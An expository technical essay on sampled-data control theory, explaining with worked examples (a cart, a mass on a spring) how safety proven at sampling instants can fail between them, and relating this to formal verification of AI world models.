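# Safety between samples: when discrete-time guarantees hold for continuous-time systems

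## What does a discrete-time safety guarantee say about a continuous system?

In a sampled-data system, a digital controller reads and acts on a continuously changing physical process only at separate instants. Autopilots, robots and computer-controlled chemical plants all work this way. Engineers often describe such a system with a discrete-time model, which gives the state at each reading as a function of the state and command at the previous one. They then prove that the model is safe, meaning that the system will not be in a forbidden state at any reading. But the physical system also passes through states between readings, and the proof may not cover those. Control theorists have studied this gap for decades. It now also matters for AI safety, where some researchers want to prove that an AI agent is safe relative to a model of its environment.

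### The loop

Take a vehicle that must stop before a wall. A sensor measures its position and speed. Every T seconds (the sampling period) a sampler passes the current measurement to the controller, which computes an acceleration. A hold circuit keeps that acceleration constant until the next one arrives, and the vehicle, which control engineers call the plant, responds to it continuously. The usual hold is the zero-order hold. If uₖ is the input that the controller computes at time kT, then

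u(t) = uₖ for kT ≤ t < (k+1)T.

"Zero-order" refers to the constant, a polynomial of degree zero, that fills each period.

Between samples, a vehicle runs open-loop, without feedback (*Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, 2025). A car moving at 20 m/s with a sampling period of 0.1 s covers two metres on a single command. The controller should allow for this movement. In the model used in *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021), the vehicle may accelerate only if it could do so for the whole control cycle and still brake in time to avoid the obstacle.

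### The exact discrete-time model

For a linear plant one can work out the effect of a held input without any approximation. Let the state x obey ẋ = Ax + Bu, where A and B are constant matrices. Multiplying by e^(−At) and rearranging gives

d/dt ( e^(−At) x(t) ) = e^(−At) B u(t).

Now integrate from kT to some later time t in the same period. The input has the constant value uₖ there, so it comes out of the integral:

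x(t) = e^(A(t−kT)) x(kT) + ( ∫₀^(t−kT) e^(As) ds ) B uₖ.

Setting t = (k+1)T and writing xₖ for x(kT) gives the exact discrete-time model:

xₖ₊₁ = e^(AT) xₖ + ( ∫₀^T e^(As) ds ) B uₖ.

*On the Effect of Sampling-Time Jitter* (2025) uses the same formula for periods of unequal length, so both matrices change from one period to the next. Before the last substitution, the formula gives the state at every instant of the period, but the substitution keeps only the endpoint. Lall's Stanford lecture slides, *Discrete-time systems and standard forms*, make this explicit by defining the discrete state as only the value of the continuous state at the sampling instants.

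A point mass whose input is its acceleration makes the formula concrete. The state is the position p and the velocity v, with ṗ = v and v̇ = u. Here A² = 0, so the exponential series stops after two terms and e^(As) = I + As. The integral then gives T²/2 for the position and T for the velocity:

pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + T vₖ + (T²/2) uₖ

vₖ₊₁ = vₖ + T uₖ

*Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) applies these two lines to a car that must stop within a distance d. Before the controller accepts a proposed acceleration a, it computes how hard the car would have to brake after holding a for a full period, which is (v + aT)² / (2(d − vT − aT²/2)). The speed and distance in that fraction come directly from the exact model. If v + aT is negative, the car stops before the period ends, so the end-of-period values no longer describe it, and the paper uses another expression.

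Nonlinear plants have an exact discrete-time model too, but one can rarely write it down, so designers mostly work with approximations.

### Two guarantees

A safety function h assigns a number to each state x, and the safe set S contains all states with h(x) ≥ 0. For the vehicle, h can be the distance left to the wall. S is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in S stays in S. A vehicle in S may be unable to stay there, for example if it is a metre from the wall at motorway speed. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, therefore look for a smaller set that is control-invariant, meaning that from every state in the set, some admissible input signal keeps the trajectory inside it forever.

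They define safety once for continuous time and once for discrete time. For a trajectory x(t) of the physical system the two requirements are:

| Guarantee | Requirement |
|---|---|
| At the samples | h(x(kT)) ≥ 0 for every integer k ≥ 0 |
| At all times | h(x(t)) ≥ 0 for every real t ≥ 0 |

A system that is safe at all times t is also safe at every sampling instant kT, but safety at those instants does not guarantee safety between them, even if the discrete-time model is exact.

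For example, suppose a small cart has a motor that can accelerate it at up to 2 m/s² in either direction. The cart must not cross a line on the floor. Crossing the line, unlike hitting a wall, would not disturb the motion, so the model stays exact throughout. The sampling period is one second, which is slow but keeps the numbers round. At the first sample, the cart is 0.1 m from the line and moving towards it at 1 m/s. The controller commands full reverse, −2 m/s². According to the exact model, the distance at the next sample is 0.1 − 1 + 1 = 0.1 m, and the cart is then moving away at 1 m/s. The controller now commands +1 m/s² for one period, which leaves the cart at rest 0.6 m from the line, and then commands zero acceleration. The sampled distances in metres are 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.6 and so on, all of them positive and correct.

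During the first period, however, the distance t seconds after the sample is 0.1 − t + t². The cart crosses the line after about 0.11 s, is 0.15 m past it at half a second, and gets back behind it only after about 0.89 s. It spends more than three quarters of the period in the forbidden zone, and a log of the readings would not record this. If the line were a wall, the cart would have hit it at about 0.77 m/s.

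No better controller could have prevented this. Stopping from 1 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 0.25 m, and the cart had 0.1 m. The starting state was already lost in continuous time, yet a discrete-time analysis counts it as safe. One can read this off the equation that Wang and colleagues give for the discrete-time safety value, the best achievable worst-case distance to failure:

V(x) = min { l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) },

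where l(x) is the distance to failure in state x and f is the discrete-time model. The equation evaluates l only at the steps. For the cart's starting state it gives V = 0.1 m, whereas the continuous-time value is −0.15 m. So the set of states from which safety is possible is itself too large. There is a trap in the vocabulary here as well: when a discrete-time text describes a system as safe "at all times", it means at all steps.

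The standard tests for invariance differ between continuous and discrete time for the same reason. A continuous trajectory can leave a set only through its boundary. If h is smooth and its gradient does not vanish on the boundary, the continuous-time test therefore only needs to check that at each boundary point some input keeps h from decreasing. A discrete-time step can take a state from deep inside the set to the outside, so the discrete-time test must check that every state in the set has an input that keeps the next state in the set. It does not check the trajectory between those two states.

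Researchers disagree on how much this matters. In *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2022) define forward invariance at the sample times only. They argue that conditions strong enough to cover the time between samples depend on quantities that are hard to estimate, and tend to make the controller very conservative or require impractically high sampling rates. They also argue that at high rates, the violations between samples can be too small to matter or even to detect. This is true for the cart, which could cross the line by at most 25 micrometres if the period were 10 ms instead of one second and the distances at both ends of the period were positive. In *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023) look for controllers that allow no violations, because even a small one may be catastrophic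 in a safety-critical system. Ames is a co-author of both papers. I would not call either premise wrong in general, since an overshoot that is tolerable for a warehouse cart may be intolerable for a surgical robot. But someone has to calculate the overshoot before calling it negligible, because the guarantee at the samples does not give its size.

Recent papers often state that a guarantee at sampled times does not by itself cover the time between them. *OcclusionCBF* (2026), on robots that navigate among hidden moving obstacles, proves its theorem for constraints enforced at every moment of a look-ahead interval. The robot's program enforces them at only finitely many moments, and the paper notes that this does not exclude violations in between. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) obtains a guarantee at the sampling times. Extending it to the time between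 them requires assuming a bound on how fast the estimation error can grow.

### Two separate errors

Bahati and colleagues distinguish two ways a discrete-time safety proof can fail on a physical system. The model may predict the wrong state at the next sample, or it may predict that state correctly while the system leaves the safe set between samples.

The cart can show both. Suppose a designer drops the term (T²/2)u from the position formula, a common simplification for short periods. From 1.5 m away, at 1 m/s towards the line and with a command of +2 m/s², the simplified model predicts a distance of 0.5 m at the next sample. The true distance is −0.5 m. Compare this with the earlier case:

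| Model and start | Predicted distance at next sample | True distance there | Smallest true distance in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified model, 1.5 m from the line | 0.5 m | −0.5 m | −0.5 m |
| Exact model, 0.1 m from the line | 0.1 m | 0.1 m | −0.15 m |

A more accurate model fixes the failure in the first row but not the one in the second, where the one-step error (the distance between the predicted and the true state at the next sample) is already zero. The usual way to validate a model is to compare its predictions with logged readings, which measures the error only at the samples. A model can therefore match every reading exactly and still be used to "prove" the safety of a system that collides between samples.

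### What a verifier proves about a world model

The same distinction applies to proofs about AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees that rest on three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its environment. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier either proves that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to, relative to the same model.

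They formally define a world model as a function that takes a world state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The exact model of the cart is a simple case, with one certain outcome for each state and action. If the specification requires the distance to the line to be at least zero at every step, a verifier can prove that the controller described above meets it from the given start. The cart still crosses the line between steps, even though the proof is valid and the world model is exact.

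Allowing for errors in the world model does not extend a discrete-time guarantee to the time between readings. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example of such an allowance. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, then a policy that provably meets an n-step specification in the model should meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For the cart, ε is zero and the bound is 1, which is correct but applies only to the n readings.

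Their definition addresses this problem by requiring the world model to cover all potential future effects that are relevant to the specification. If the specification is that the cart never crosses the line, even an accurate map from step to step fails this requirement, because it leaves out crossings between steps. To find this gap, one has to compare the specification that the verifier used with the one that people meant, because checking the proof will not reveal it.

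Learned models raise the same issue. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn world models that are both predictive and open to formal analysis. If such a model is trained only on records of state, action and next state, it has no data about the motion between samples, and more such records will reduce only the error at the samples.

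A proof can cover the whole period if the model includes the continuous motion. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, illustrate this with a simple car that must keep its position p positive. The controller runs at least once every T seconds and sets the velocity v directly, choosing any v with p + Tv > 0. In their model, the motion follows the differential equation ṗ = v and may stop at any moment up to T. The theorem requires p > 0 wherever the motion stops, so it covers every instant in the period. The controller checks only the position at the end of the period. That is enough here because at constant velocity the position always lies between p and p + Tv, and both are positive. Under constant acceleration, the position follows a parabola, which can dip below zero between two positive endpoints, as the cart's did.

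## How can a system be safe at every sample and unsafe in between?

The cart in the previous section crossed its line once and then came to rest in a safe place. Other systems break a limit during every sampling period but satisfy it at every reading. Sometimes the plant naturally oscillates in step with the sampling. In other cases the controller creates the oscillation, because it drives the error to zero at the readings and has no information about the error between them.

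### A mass on a spring

Take a mass on a frictionless spring. Its position p is measured from the spring's rest point, its velocity is v, and an actuator can move the rest point to u. The motion obeys

ṗ = v, v̇ = −ω²p + ω²u,

where ω is the angular frequency, so that a free mass completes one oscillation in 2π/ω seconds. If the controller holds u constant after a reading (p₀, v₀), then t seconds later

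p(t) = u + (p₀ − u) cos ωt + (v₀/ω) sin ωt

v(t) = v₀ cos ωt − ω(p₀ − u) sin ωt.

If the sampling period is exactly one oscillation, T = 2π/ω, then at the next sample the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0, so the exact discrete-time model is pₖ₊₁ = pₖ and vₖ₊₁ = vₖ. This is the identity map, which does not depend on the input. If the position is zero at one sample, it is zero at every sample.

Let ω = 2π radians per second, so that T is one second, and suppose the mass must stay within 0.5 m of the origin. The safety function is h = 0.5 − |p|. The mass starts at p = 0 with v = 2π m/s, and the controller leaves u at zero. Every reading gives p = 0 and h = 0.5, the maximum value of h. The true position is sin 2πt, which has an amplitude of v/ω = 1 m, twice the limit. The mass is outside the limit two thirds of the time, and h falls to −0.5 twice a second.

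No held input can prevent this. Under a constant input u, the mass swings about the point u with amplitude √(u² + 1), so its greatest distance from the origin is |u| + √(u² + 1), which is at least 1 m. The input has no effect on the state at the next reading, so the same situation recurs a second later.

The readings contain one clue to the motion between samples, which is that the velocity is always 2π m/s yet the position never changes. An engineer would find this odd, but a verifier that has only the identity map and a constraint on p has no basis for flagging it, because nothing in the map connects v to the motion of p. If the sensor measures only position, the readings don't contain this clue.

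T does not have to match the oscillation exactly for sampling to miss excursions from the band. With a sampling period of 0.99 s, the readings drift slowly away from zero, and the first one outside the band comes at 8.91 s. By then the mass has left the band 18 times. With a period of 0.9 s, the first reading after the start is −0.59 m, which is already outside the band.

### Jury's hidden oscillations

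Jury (1957), in *Hidden oscillations in sampled-data control systems*, studied this effect when the standard tool for such systems was the z-transform. The z-transform turns the samples of a signal y into a function of a complex variable z:

Y(z) = Σ y(kT) z⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The z-transform depends only on the sampled values, so it is the same for any two signals that agree at the samples, even if they differ in between. Jury traced the hidden oscillations to the open-loop transfer function, which describes how the plant responds without feedback. If the plant's open-loop impulse response oscillates, the sampled system's response also oscillates between samples. The z-transform method fails to show these oscillations once the sampling period reaches half their period. For the mass on the spring, the threshold is T = 0.5 s.

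The threshold comes from the fact that different frequencies can look the same at the samples. Write ωₛ = 2π/T for the sampling frequency. A sinusoid of frequency ω and one of frequency ω + ωₛ agree at every instant kT, because their phases there differ by 2πk, a whole number of turns. Braslavsky, Meinsma and colleagues (1995), in *On a Key Sampling Formula Relating the Laplace and Z Transforms*, give the general relation. If G is the Laplace transform of a continuous signal and G_d the z-transform of its samples, then, for signals without jumps that start from zero,

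G_d(e^(sT)) = (1/T) Σ G(s + jnωₛ), summed over all integers n.

Each frequency in the samples therefore combines contributions from infinitely many frequencies in the signal, an effect called aliasing. Many textbooks give the formula without a rigorous proof, and it needs a condition on how much the signal varies. Braslavsky and colleagues construct a bounded, continuous signal that oscillates faster and faster, for which both transforms exist but the sum does not converge.

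At T = 1 s, the spring's oscillation of one cycle per second folds onto frequency zero and appears as a constant. At T = 0.9 s, it folds onto one ninth of a cycle per second, so the readings show an oscillation with a period of nine seconds. Above Jury's threshold, the samples may show an oscillation, but not at its true frequency.

The usual remedy for aliasing, a low-pass filter between the sensor and the sampler, does not help with safety. Engineers filter before sampling because no later processing can separate frequencies that have folded together, as Mirkin explains in *Control Theory*, a set of lecture slides from the Technion. The filter removes the fast oscillation from the measurement, which stops the controller from reacting to a false slow one, but the mass keeps swinging.

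Jury's remedy was the modified z-transform, which applies the same sum to samples taken at a shifted instant. One way to write it is

Y(z, m) = Σ y((k + m)T) z⁻ᵏ, with 0 ≤ m < 1.

Here m is the fraction of the period by which one shifts the samples. For the mass on the spring with T = 1 s, y(k + m) = sin 2πm for every k, and the sum is

Y(z, m) = sin(2πm) · z/(z − 1).

At m = 0 this is zero, as before. At m = 1/4 it is the transform of a constant 1 metre, the height of the swing. The final-value theorem gives the value that a sequence settles to as the limit of (z − 1)Y as z approaches 1. Here that limit is sin 2πm, which traces the whole hidden wave as m runs from 0 to 1. Jury's paper states initial-value and final-value theorems for the modified transform and uses the transform to analyse two systems with hidden oscillations.

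Yamamoto points out in *A Retrospective View on Sampled-Data Control Systems* that the method recovers the motion between samples only after someone has specified the controller. It can check a finished design, but the design is still based only on the samples.

### Pathological sampling

For a linear plant ẋ = Ax + Bu, one can tell from the eigenvalues of A which sampling periods hide part of the motion. Left to itself, the component of the state that belongs to an eigenvalue λ grows or decays as e^(λt), so from one sample to the next it changes by the factor e^(λT). Two different eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂ give the same factor exactly when

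λ₁ − λ₂ = 2πjn/T for some nonzero integer n.

Mirkin calls sampling pathological when two of the plant's poles satisfy this condition. The spring's eigenvalues, jω and −jω, differ by 2jω, so its pathological sampling periods are the multiples of half the spring's oscillation period. The shortest is Jury's threshold.

Sampling can remove two properties that controllers depend on, controllability and observability. A plant is controllable if some input can take it from any state to any other, and observable if its measured outputs, together with the known inputs, determine its state. When two components change by the same factor at every step, a single sensor measures a fixed mixture of them and cannot separate them. A single actuator likewise pushes them in a fixed proportion and cannot steer them independently. A plant with one input and one output then loses both properties, even if it had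 them in continuous time.

The spring sampled every half second makes this concrete. Its exact model is

pₖ₊₁ = −pₖ + 2uₖ

vₖ₊₁ = −vₖ.

The controller can set the sampled position to any value, but it cannot affect the sampled velocity, which only changes sign from one sample to the next and does not enter the equation for the sampled position. If a mass starts at p = 0 with v = 2π m/s and the controller leaves u at zero, every position reading is zero, yet the mass swings one metre to each side between samples. Mirkin shows that the transfer function from input to sampled position drops from second to first order at two samples per oscillation and is identically zero at one sample per oscillation. The missing dynamics remain in the plant, in what Mirkin calls the controller's blind spot.

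Sampling fast enough avoids the problem. The condition cannot hold if 2π/T exceeds the largest difference between the imaginary parts of the eigenvalues, which for the spring means T < 0.5 s. Choosing such a T requires knowing the plant's fastest oscillation, even if the designer left it out of the model.

Mirkin also states that if sampling is not pathological with respect to any unstable pole of the plant, then a controller stabilises the discrete-time model exactly when it stabilises the sampled-data system. A proof about the samples can therefore be enough for stability, but it is not enough for a constraint, even where the theorem applies. With a little damping, the spring's swings shrink by about a tenth each second but keep their frequency. The plant is then stable, so the theorem's condition holds at T = 1 s. If the spring starts as before, its position is e^(−0.1t) sin 2πt. This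 is zero at every reading, but it exceeds the 0.5 m limit fourteen times in the first seven seconds, after which the swings are too small to reach it. The cart in the previous section is a simpler counterexample, because both its eigenvalues are zero and so no sampling period is pathological for it, yet it crossed the line.

### Ripple that the controller creates

The cart has no natural oscillation, but a controller can make it oscillate because of the zeros of the discrete-time model. A number λ is a zero if there is an input that is multiplied by λ at each step, and a matching starting state, for which the output is zero at every sample even though the plant keeps moving. If that output is the control error, the controller appears to be working perfectly.

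The exact model of the cart has the transfer function (T²/2)(z + 1)/(z − 1)² from acceleration to position, with a zero at −1. The physical cart has no zero at all. The one in the model comes from sampling, so control engineers call it a sampling zero. The special input for λ = −1 is an acceleration that reverses at every step: u, −u, u, and so on. If the cart starts a period with velocity −uT/2, its displacement t seconds later is

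−(uT/2)t + (u/2)t² = −(u/2) t (T − t),

which is zero at both ends of the period and reaches uT²/8 in size in the middle. The velocity at the end is +uT/2, which is what the reversed command needs to repeat the pattern on the other side. With the cart's top acceleration of 2 m/s² and T = 1 s, the ripple is 0.25 m. The cart that started 0.1 m from the line and moved towards it at 1 m/s was in exactly this state. Had its controller kept alternating between full reverse and full forward, every reading would have been 0.1 m, while the cart moved between 0.15 m past the line and 0.35 m short of it indefinitely.

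Nobody would program that pattern deliberately. It appears when a designer tries to make the sampled error vanish as fast as possible by inverting the model, which puts the factor z + 1 into the denominator of the controller. For T = 1 s, one such controller is

uₖ = −uₖ₋₁ + 4eₖ − 2eₖ₋₁,

where e is the target position minus the measured one. Once two successive errors are zero, the rule reduces to uₖ = −uₖ₋₁, and the command keeps reversing. Mirkin derives a controller for the same plant that does not cancel the zero. It is a deadbeat controller, meaning that the error at the samples becomes exactly zero after finitely many steps, and for T = 1 s its rule is

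uₖ = −0.75uₖ₋₁ + 2.5eₖ − 1.5eₖ₋₁.

Suppose each controller has to move the cart from rest to a target one sixth of a metre away. Calculating the steps from the exact model gives the following readings, in metres, and commands, in m/s²:

| Time (s) | Position, zero cancelled | Command | Position, Mirkin's controller | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.33 | −1.67 | 0.21 | −0.67 |
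| 2 | 0.17 | 2 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.17 | −2 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 2 | 0.17 | 0 |

The first controller's cart never stops swinging 0.25 m to either side of the target, between about −0.08 m and 0.42 m, while Mirkin's cart is at rest from the third second on. The position readings don't show this swing, and they make the first controller look better because it reaches the target a second earlier. The ripple is visible in the column of commands, so a log of the inputs is more useful than a log of the positions for detecting this kind of fault.

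Discrete-time theory has a test that catches this example. A closed loop is internally stable if every signal in it, including the command, settles after a disturbance. Mirkin's criterion is that all roots of the loop's characteristic polynomial lie strictly inside the unit circle. This example fails because the cancelled factor leaves a root at −1, on the circle. But a sampling zero can also lie just inside the circle. If friction slows the cart, so that v̇ = u − v, the zero for T = 1 s moves to about −0.72. A controller that cancels this zero passes the test, but the ripple shrinks by only 28% per period. It takes seven periods to fall to a tenth of its initial size, and the sampled error can be zero that whole time.

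Faster sampling cures pathological sampling but does not remove sampling zeros. Mirkin's slides show that as T shrinks, these zeros approach fixed values that depend only on the plant's pole excess, the number of its poles minus the number of its zeros. For an excess of two, as with the cart, the limit is −1. For an excess of three, the limits are about −0.27 and −3.73, and for larger excesses at least one limit also lies outside the unit circle. Cancelling a zero outside the unit circle requires a command that grows without bound.

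In *A Renewed Look at Zeros of Sampled-Data Systems*, Yamamoto, Yamamoto and Niculescu (2017) study the plant 1/((s + 1)(s + 2)(s + 3)) sampled every 0.5 s. One of its sampling zeros is −1.867. They plot the output for the matching input, which is multiplied by −1.867 at each step and so grows more than 500-fold in ten periods (five seconds). The output is zero at every sample and nonzero everywhere else. They attribute the extra zeros to the hold and the sampler acting at the same instants. They also prove that, if the plant has no zero at the origin, the output at almost any fixed point within the period is nonzero in every period. One more reading per period, at almost any point, would therefore reveal the ripple.

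A controller that updates its command more often than it reads the output can make the output oscillate between readings without cancelling a zero. Because the input can change between readings, this ripple can occur even when the readings have converged to the target. Kamiya, Sato and colleagues study this arrangement in *Ripple Rejection for a Multirate Control System Including an Integrator*. An existing method removes the ripple without altering the response at the samples, but it does not work if the plant contains an integrator, as the cart does. Their paper proposes a way around this limitation.

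### Lifting: keeping the whole interval

Designing against ripple requires a model that includes the time between samples. Yamamoto recalls being puzzled as a student by lectures that began with a diagram of a continuous plant and a digital controller, then placed an imaginary sampler at the plant's output and analysed that system instead. The lectures did this because the tools of linear control, such as transfer functions and frequency responses, require a time-invariant system, one that responds to a delayed input with the same response, equally delayed. A sampled-data system is not time-invariant, since the controller corrects a disturbance promptly if it arrives just before a reading but almost a full period later if it arrives just after.

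If the delay is exactly T, however, the response does shift unchanged, because the sampler's clock is in the same position. Lifting makes use of this. It cuts a signal f into pieces of length T and treats each piece as a single item in a sequence:

fₖ(θ) = f(kT + θ), for 0 ≤ θ < T.

The kth item is a whole function of θ, whereas ordinary sampling would keep only the number f(kT). Laying these functions end to end gives back f, so no information is lost. Yamamoto describes the idea as almost idiotically straightforward, though it came only after a long struggle with the problem.

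The next step is to write the plant in these terms. Let the plant be ẋ = Ax + Bu with output y = Cx. Solving the equation over one period gives

xₖ₊₁ = e^(AT) xₖ + ∫₀^T e^(A(T−τ)) B uₖ(τ) dτ

yₖ(θ) = C e^(Aθ) xₖ + ∫₀^θ C e^(A(θ−τ)) B uₖ(τ) dτ.

For a held input, the first line is the exact discrete-time model. The second line adds the output at every θ within the period. The matrices and integrals are the same for every k, so the lifted plant is a time-invariant discrete-time system whose inputs and outputs are functions. An engineer can connect it to a digital controller, which is also a time-invariant discrete-time system, and define a transfer function for the whole loop.

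When the mass on the spring is sampled once per oscillation, every sampled position is 0. The lifted output is also the same at every step, but each step contains the whole function sin 2πθ, with its full amplitude of 1 m. Lifting also removes the sampling zeros. Yamamoto and colleagues prove that the nonzero zeros of a lifted plant with one input and one output are exactly the numbers e^(μT), where μ is a zero of the continuous plant.

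Lifting also preserves a signal's energy, the integral of its square, so the energy of f is the sum of the energies of its pieces. Yamamoto and Khargonekar (1996), in *Frequency Response of Sampled-Data Systems*, use this to define a gain for the sampled-data system at each frequency. They consider every function that an input could follow within one period and take the largest ratio of output size to input size, where size is the square root of energy. This covers all the frequencies that alias onto the one in question. The maximum gain over all frequencies is the H∞ norm, the greatest factor by which the loop can amplify the size of any disturbance, measured in continuous time. Although the lifted signals are functions, the computation reduces to an eigenvalue problem with ordinary matrices. In one of their examples, a digital integrator running every 0.1 s controls the plant 1/(s + 1).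 The peak gain is above 1, whereas the same loop with a continuous controller has a peak gain of exactly 1, so sampling increases the worst-case amplification in this loop.

### Two designs for one plant

Yamamoto uses lifting to compare two controller designs for the same unstable plant. Both minimise an H2 norm, which measures the energy of the system's response to an impulse. The first design discretises the plant and minimises the norm of the discrete-time model. The second minimises the energy of the continuous-time response, averaged over impulses arriving at any moment in the first sampling period.

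The first controller's frequency response looks better than the second's when evaluated on its own discrete-time model, but it is worse on the continuous plant. The first controller's two curves are similar at low frequencies, but the continuous-time curve has a sharp peak near the Nyquist frequency, which is half the sampling frequency. The same problem appears in the impulse responses. Both controllers bring the output to zero very quickly at the sampling instants. Between samples, however, the first controller, a discrete-time design, leaves large ripples that repeat every two sampling periods, as the cart's alternating commands do. The second, a sampled-data design, largely suppresses these ripples.

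Yamamoto chose this single example to illustrate the theory, and it doesn't show how often the ranking reverses in practice. The reversal is worrying because it didn't come from a mistake. The discretisation was exact at the samples and the optimisation worked as intended, but a designer who compared the two controllers on the discrete-time model would still have picked the wrong one.

*A Framework for Generalized Sampled-Data Control Systems* (Oishi, 1997) shows that such differences do not always fade as the sampling period T shrinks. In its example, the controller must minimise the energy gain from sensor noise to the output of the unstable plant 1/(s − 1). With a fixed filter in front of the sampler, the best digital controller approaches the best continuous one as T goes to zero. If the filter's bandwidth instead grows in proportion to the sampling rate, which seems a reasonable choice,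 a gap remains however small T becomes. Oishi derives necessary and sufficient conditions for the gap to close, which involve the filter and the hold as well as T.

### From energy to a constraint

A bound on energy still does not bound the position at every instant. If the mass stays within 0.5 m of the origin for a one-second period, its position signal has an energy of at most 0.25 m²·s. The hidden oscillation has an energy of 0.5 m²·s, which is enough to show that it left the band. But an energy below 0.25 m²·s does not show that the mass stayed in the band. An excursion to 1 m that lasts a tenth of a second adds at most 0.1 m²·s, so a mass that was otherwise near the origin would have a total well below 0.25 m²·s. A bound on the H∞ norm has the same weakness, and it limits the output's energy to a specific value only if the disturbance's energy has a known bound.

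Other norms come closer to guaranteeing constraints. Oishi cites work from 1992 and 1993 on L1 design for sampled-data systems, which minimises the largest output that a disturbance of limited size can cause. If a linear loop starts at rest and has a gain of γ in this sense, a disturbance that never exceeds w cannot push the output beyond γw, even between samples. This does guarantee a constraint on the output, but it does not cover a mass that starts with a velocity of 2π m/s, because the mass swings without any disturbance and its swing needs a separate bound. The guarantee also depends on linearity, and many plants with safety constraints, such as cars and robot arms, are nonlinear.

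The lifted description can express the constraint directly, as h(xₖ(θ)) ≥ 0 for every θ from 0 to T. But this gives infinitely many inequalities in each period, and the controller has to choose its input at θ = 0, before the motion occurs. Replacing them with a condition the controller can check at the sample requires a bound on how far the state can move before the next sample.

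## How far can the state move between two samples?

If a plant's state never changes faster than some speed Δ, t seconds after a sample it is at most Δt from its sampled value. This is the simplest bound on the motion between samples, and often the loosest. A designer who also knows the maximum acceleration can usually get a much smaller bound. For a vehicle that reaches at most 10 m/s, accelerates at up to 5 m/s² and is sampled every 0.1 s, the bound on how far it can get past a line between samples ranges from 1 m down to about 6 mm, depending on what the designer knows.

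### A speed limit

Write the plant as ẋ = f(x, u) and count t from the latest sample. Let Δ be the largest value of ‖f(x, u)‖ over a region D of states and all admissible inputs. The distance travelled is at most the integral of the speed, so

‖x(t) − x(0)‖ ≤ Δt

as long as the trajectory stays in D. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, prove the bound with this condition attached, and Bahati and colleagues attach a similar one. It looks circular, because Δ limits the motion only inside D, and one needs a limit on the motion to know that the state is still inside. There is a simple way out. If D contains every state within a distance ΔT of x(0), the state cannot leave D before the next sample, because it would have to cover more than that distance at a speed of at most Δ.

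Safety depends on h. If h changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance, it changes at a rate of at most V = ℓΔ, and

h(t) ≥ h(0) − Vt,

where h(t) is short for h(x(t)). If h is the distance to a line on the floor, V is simply the vehicle's top speed. A vehicle that is exactly on the line at one reading can be VT = 1 m past it just before the next.

The next reading narrows this down. The same argument, run backwards from the end of the period, gives h(t) ≥ h(T) − V(T − t). Averaging the two inequalities removes t:

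h(t) ≥ (h(0) + h(T) − VT) / 2.

If both readings are safe, the vehicle can be at most VT/2 = 0.5 m past the line in between, because it needs half the period to come back.

*ART-TEB*, a planner for mobile robots (Lee and Kim, 2025), uses this inequality with the length of the robot's path in place of VT. The result is (0.1 + 0.1 − 0.5)/2 = −0.15 m for the cart in the first section, which read 0.1 m at both samples and travelled 0.5 m in between. This is exactly the depth the cart reached. But a planner rarely knows the path length, so Lee and Kim substitute the change in position between the two poses plus the robot's radius times the change in heading. That sum is zero for the cart, so their test would pass it. The substitution is sound if the robot follows the interpolated path, but not if it swings out and returns.

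### A Lipschitz constant

Sometimes nobody has a speed limit for the whole region, but the controller can calculate the speed v₀ = ‖f(x(0), u)‖ at the sample. It then needs to know how quickly the speed can change as the state moves. A Lipschitz constant L supplies this: for a fixed input, f differs by at most L‖x − y‖ between states x and y. If r is the distance from the sampled state, the speed is at most v₀ + Lr, so r grows no faster than the solution of ṙ = v₀ + Lr that starts at zero. This is Grönwall's inequality, and the result is

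‖x(t) − x(0)‖ ≤ (v₀/L)(e^(Lt) − 1).

When LT is small, the exponential adds little to the bound, which is 5% above v₀T at LT = 0.1. The bound is 72% above v₀T at LT = 1 and about 2,200 times v₀T at LT = 10.

A servo shows how loose this bound can be. Let its position p follow a commanded position u according to ṗ = 100(u − p), so that L = 100 per second. The servo starts at p = 0 with a command of 10 mm, so its initial speed v₀ is 1 m/s. For T = 0.1 s, Grönwall's inequality gives an upper bound of 220 m on the distance it moves, but the servo moves 10 mm and stops. The bound is so loose because L measures how strongly the speed depends on the position, but not whether the speed rises or falls as the position increases. The runaway system ṗ = 1 + 100p has the same L and the same starting speed, and it does travel 220 m in that time.

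Many published versions of the formula use the region-wide speed limit Δ instead of v₀. Breeden and colleagues point out that this never helps, because anyone who has Δ can use the bound ΔT directly, and T is always smaller than (e^(LT) − 1)/L. They computed the margin for a safety filter both ways on a simulated wheeled robot at T = 0.1 s. The margin was 1.3 × 10⁵⁰ with the exponential term and 570 with ΔT, which implies an exponent of about 114. For a spacecraft, where the exponent was smaller, the margins were 14.2 with the exponential term and 2.9 with ΔT.

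*Adversarial Resilience for Sampled-Data Systems under High-Relative-Degree Safety Constraints* (2021) compares the trajectory with a point that stays at the last sample. It bounds the distance between them by an expression of the form (μ/L)(e^(LT) − 1), where μ is a speed limit and L may be any positive number. As L approaches zero, the bound decreases to μT, which is the bound given by the speed limit alone.

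If the speed is known only at the sample, Breeden and colleagues also offer a formula without an exponential. Within a distance ΔT the speed is at most v₀ + LΔT. Setting this equal to Δ gives

Δ = v₀ / (1 − LT),

which requires LT < 1. Taking the largest starting speed over all admissible inputs makes it cover any input. It is easy to compute, but the resulting distance ΔT is always larger than Grönwall's: at LT = 0.9 it is 10 times v₀T, against 1.6 times.

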